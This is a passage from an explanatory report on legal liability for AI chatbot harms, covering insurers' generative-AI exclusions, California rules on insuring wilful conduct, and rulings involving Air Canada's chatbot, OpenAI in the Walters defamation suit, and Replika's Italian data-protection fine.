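The settlement did not bind Meta's competitors, so Meta also urged them to adopt similar safety measures. OpenAI has similarly said it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company that must pay for new safeguards has a reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. Large state settlements could therefore increase companies' support for regulation, an effect that the economic models of care and damages leave out.

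### Whether insurance would pay

Some insurers now exclude claims about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. With the broadest one, a business's general liability policy does not cover injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has written wider exclusions for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Other insurers sell policies designed for AI failures, though usually with limits well below the amount of the Tesla verdict.

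These exclusions are optional, so we can't tell from their existence how many companies lack cover. They could affect businesses that use AI more than they affect the largest developers, which can negotiate their own policies or pay claims themselves. If the insurance policy of the pharmacy that offered Calder's chatbot had such an exclusion, the injured patients might be unable to recover full compensation from either company.

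The wording of a finding can also affect whether insurance pays. California law forbids insurers to cover losses that a company caused wilfully, or punitive damages. California alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. A claimant who proved deliberate wrongdoing by a small developer might win a larger award but collect less than with a finding of ordinary negligence, because the insurer might pay nothing.

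### Whether any court has decided a chatbot injury case

No court or agency appears to have found, after hearing both sides, that a chatbot caused someone's death or physical injury. Garcia's case settled, the states identified only potential violations by Character.AI, and the suits against OpenAI have not reached a verdict.

Other kinds of harm have led to contested decisions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

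OpenAI won a contested case in Georgia in 2025 without a trial. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, but the journalist did not believe it. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because Walters had not shown that the company was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for using personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. A parent suing the company could use that decision to show that it let children use the chatbot, but the decision does not cover whether the chatbot harmed any of them.
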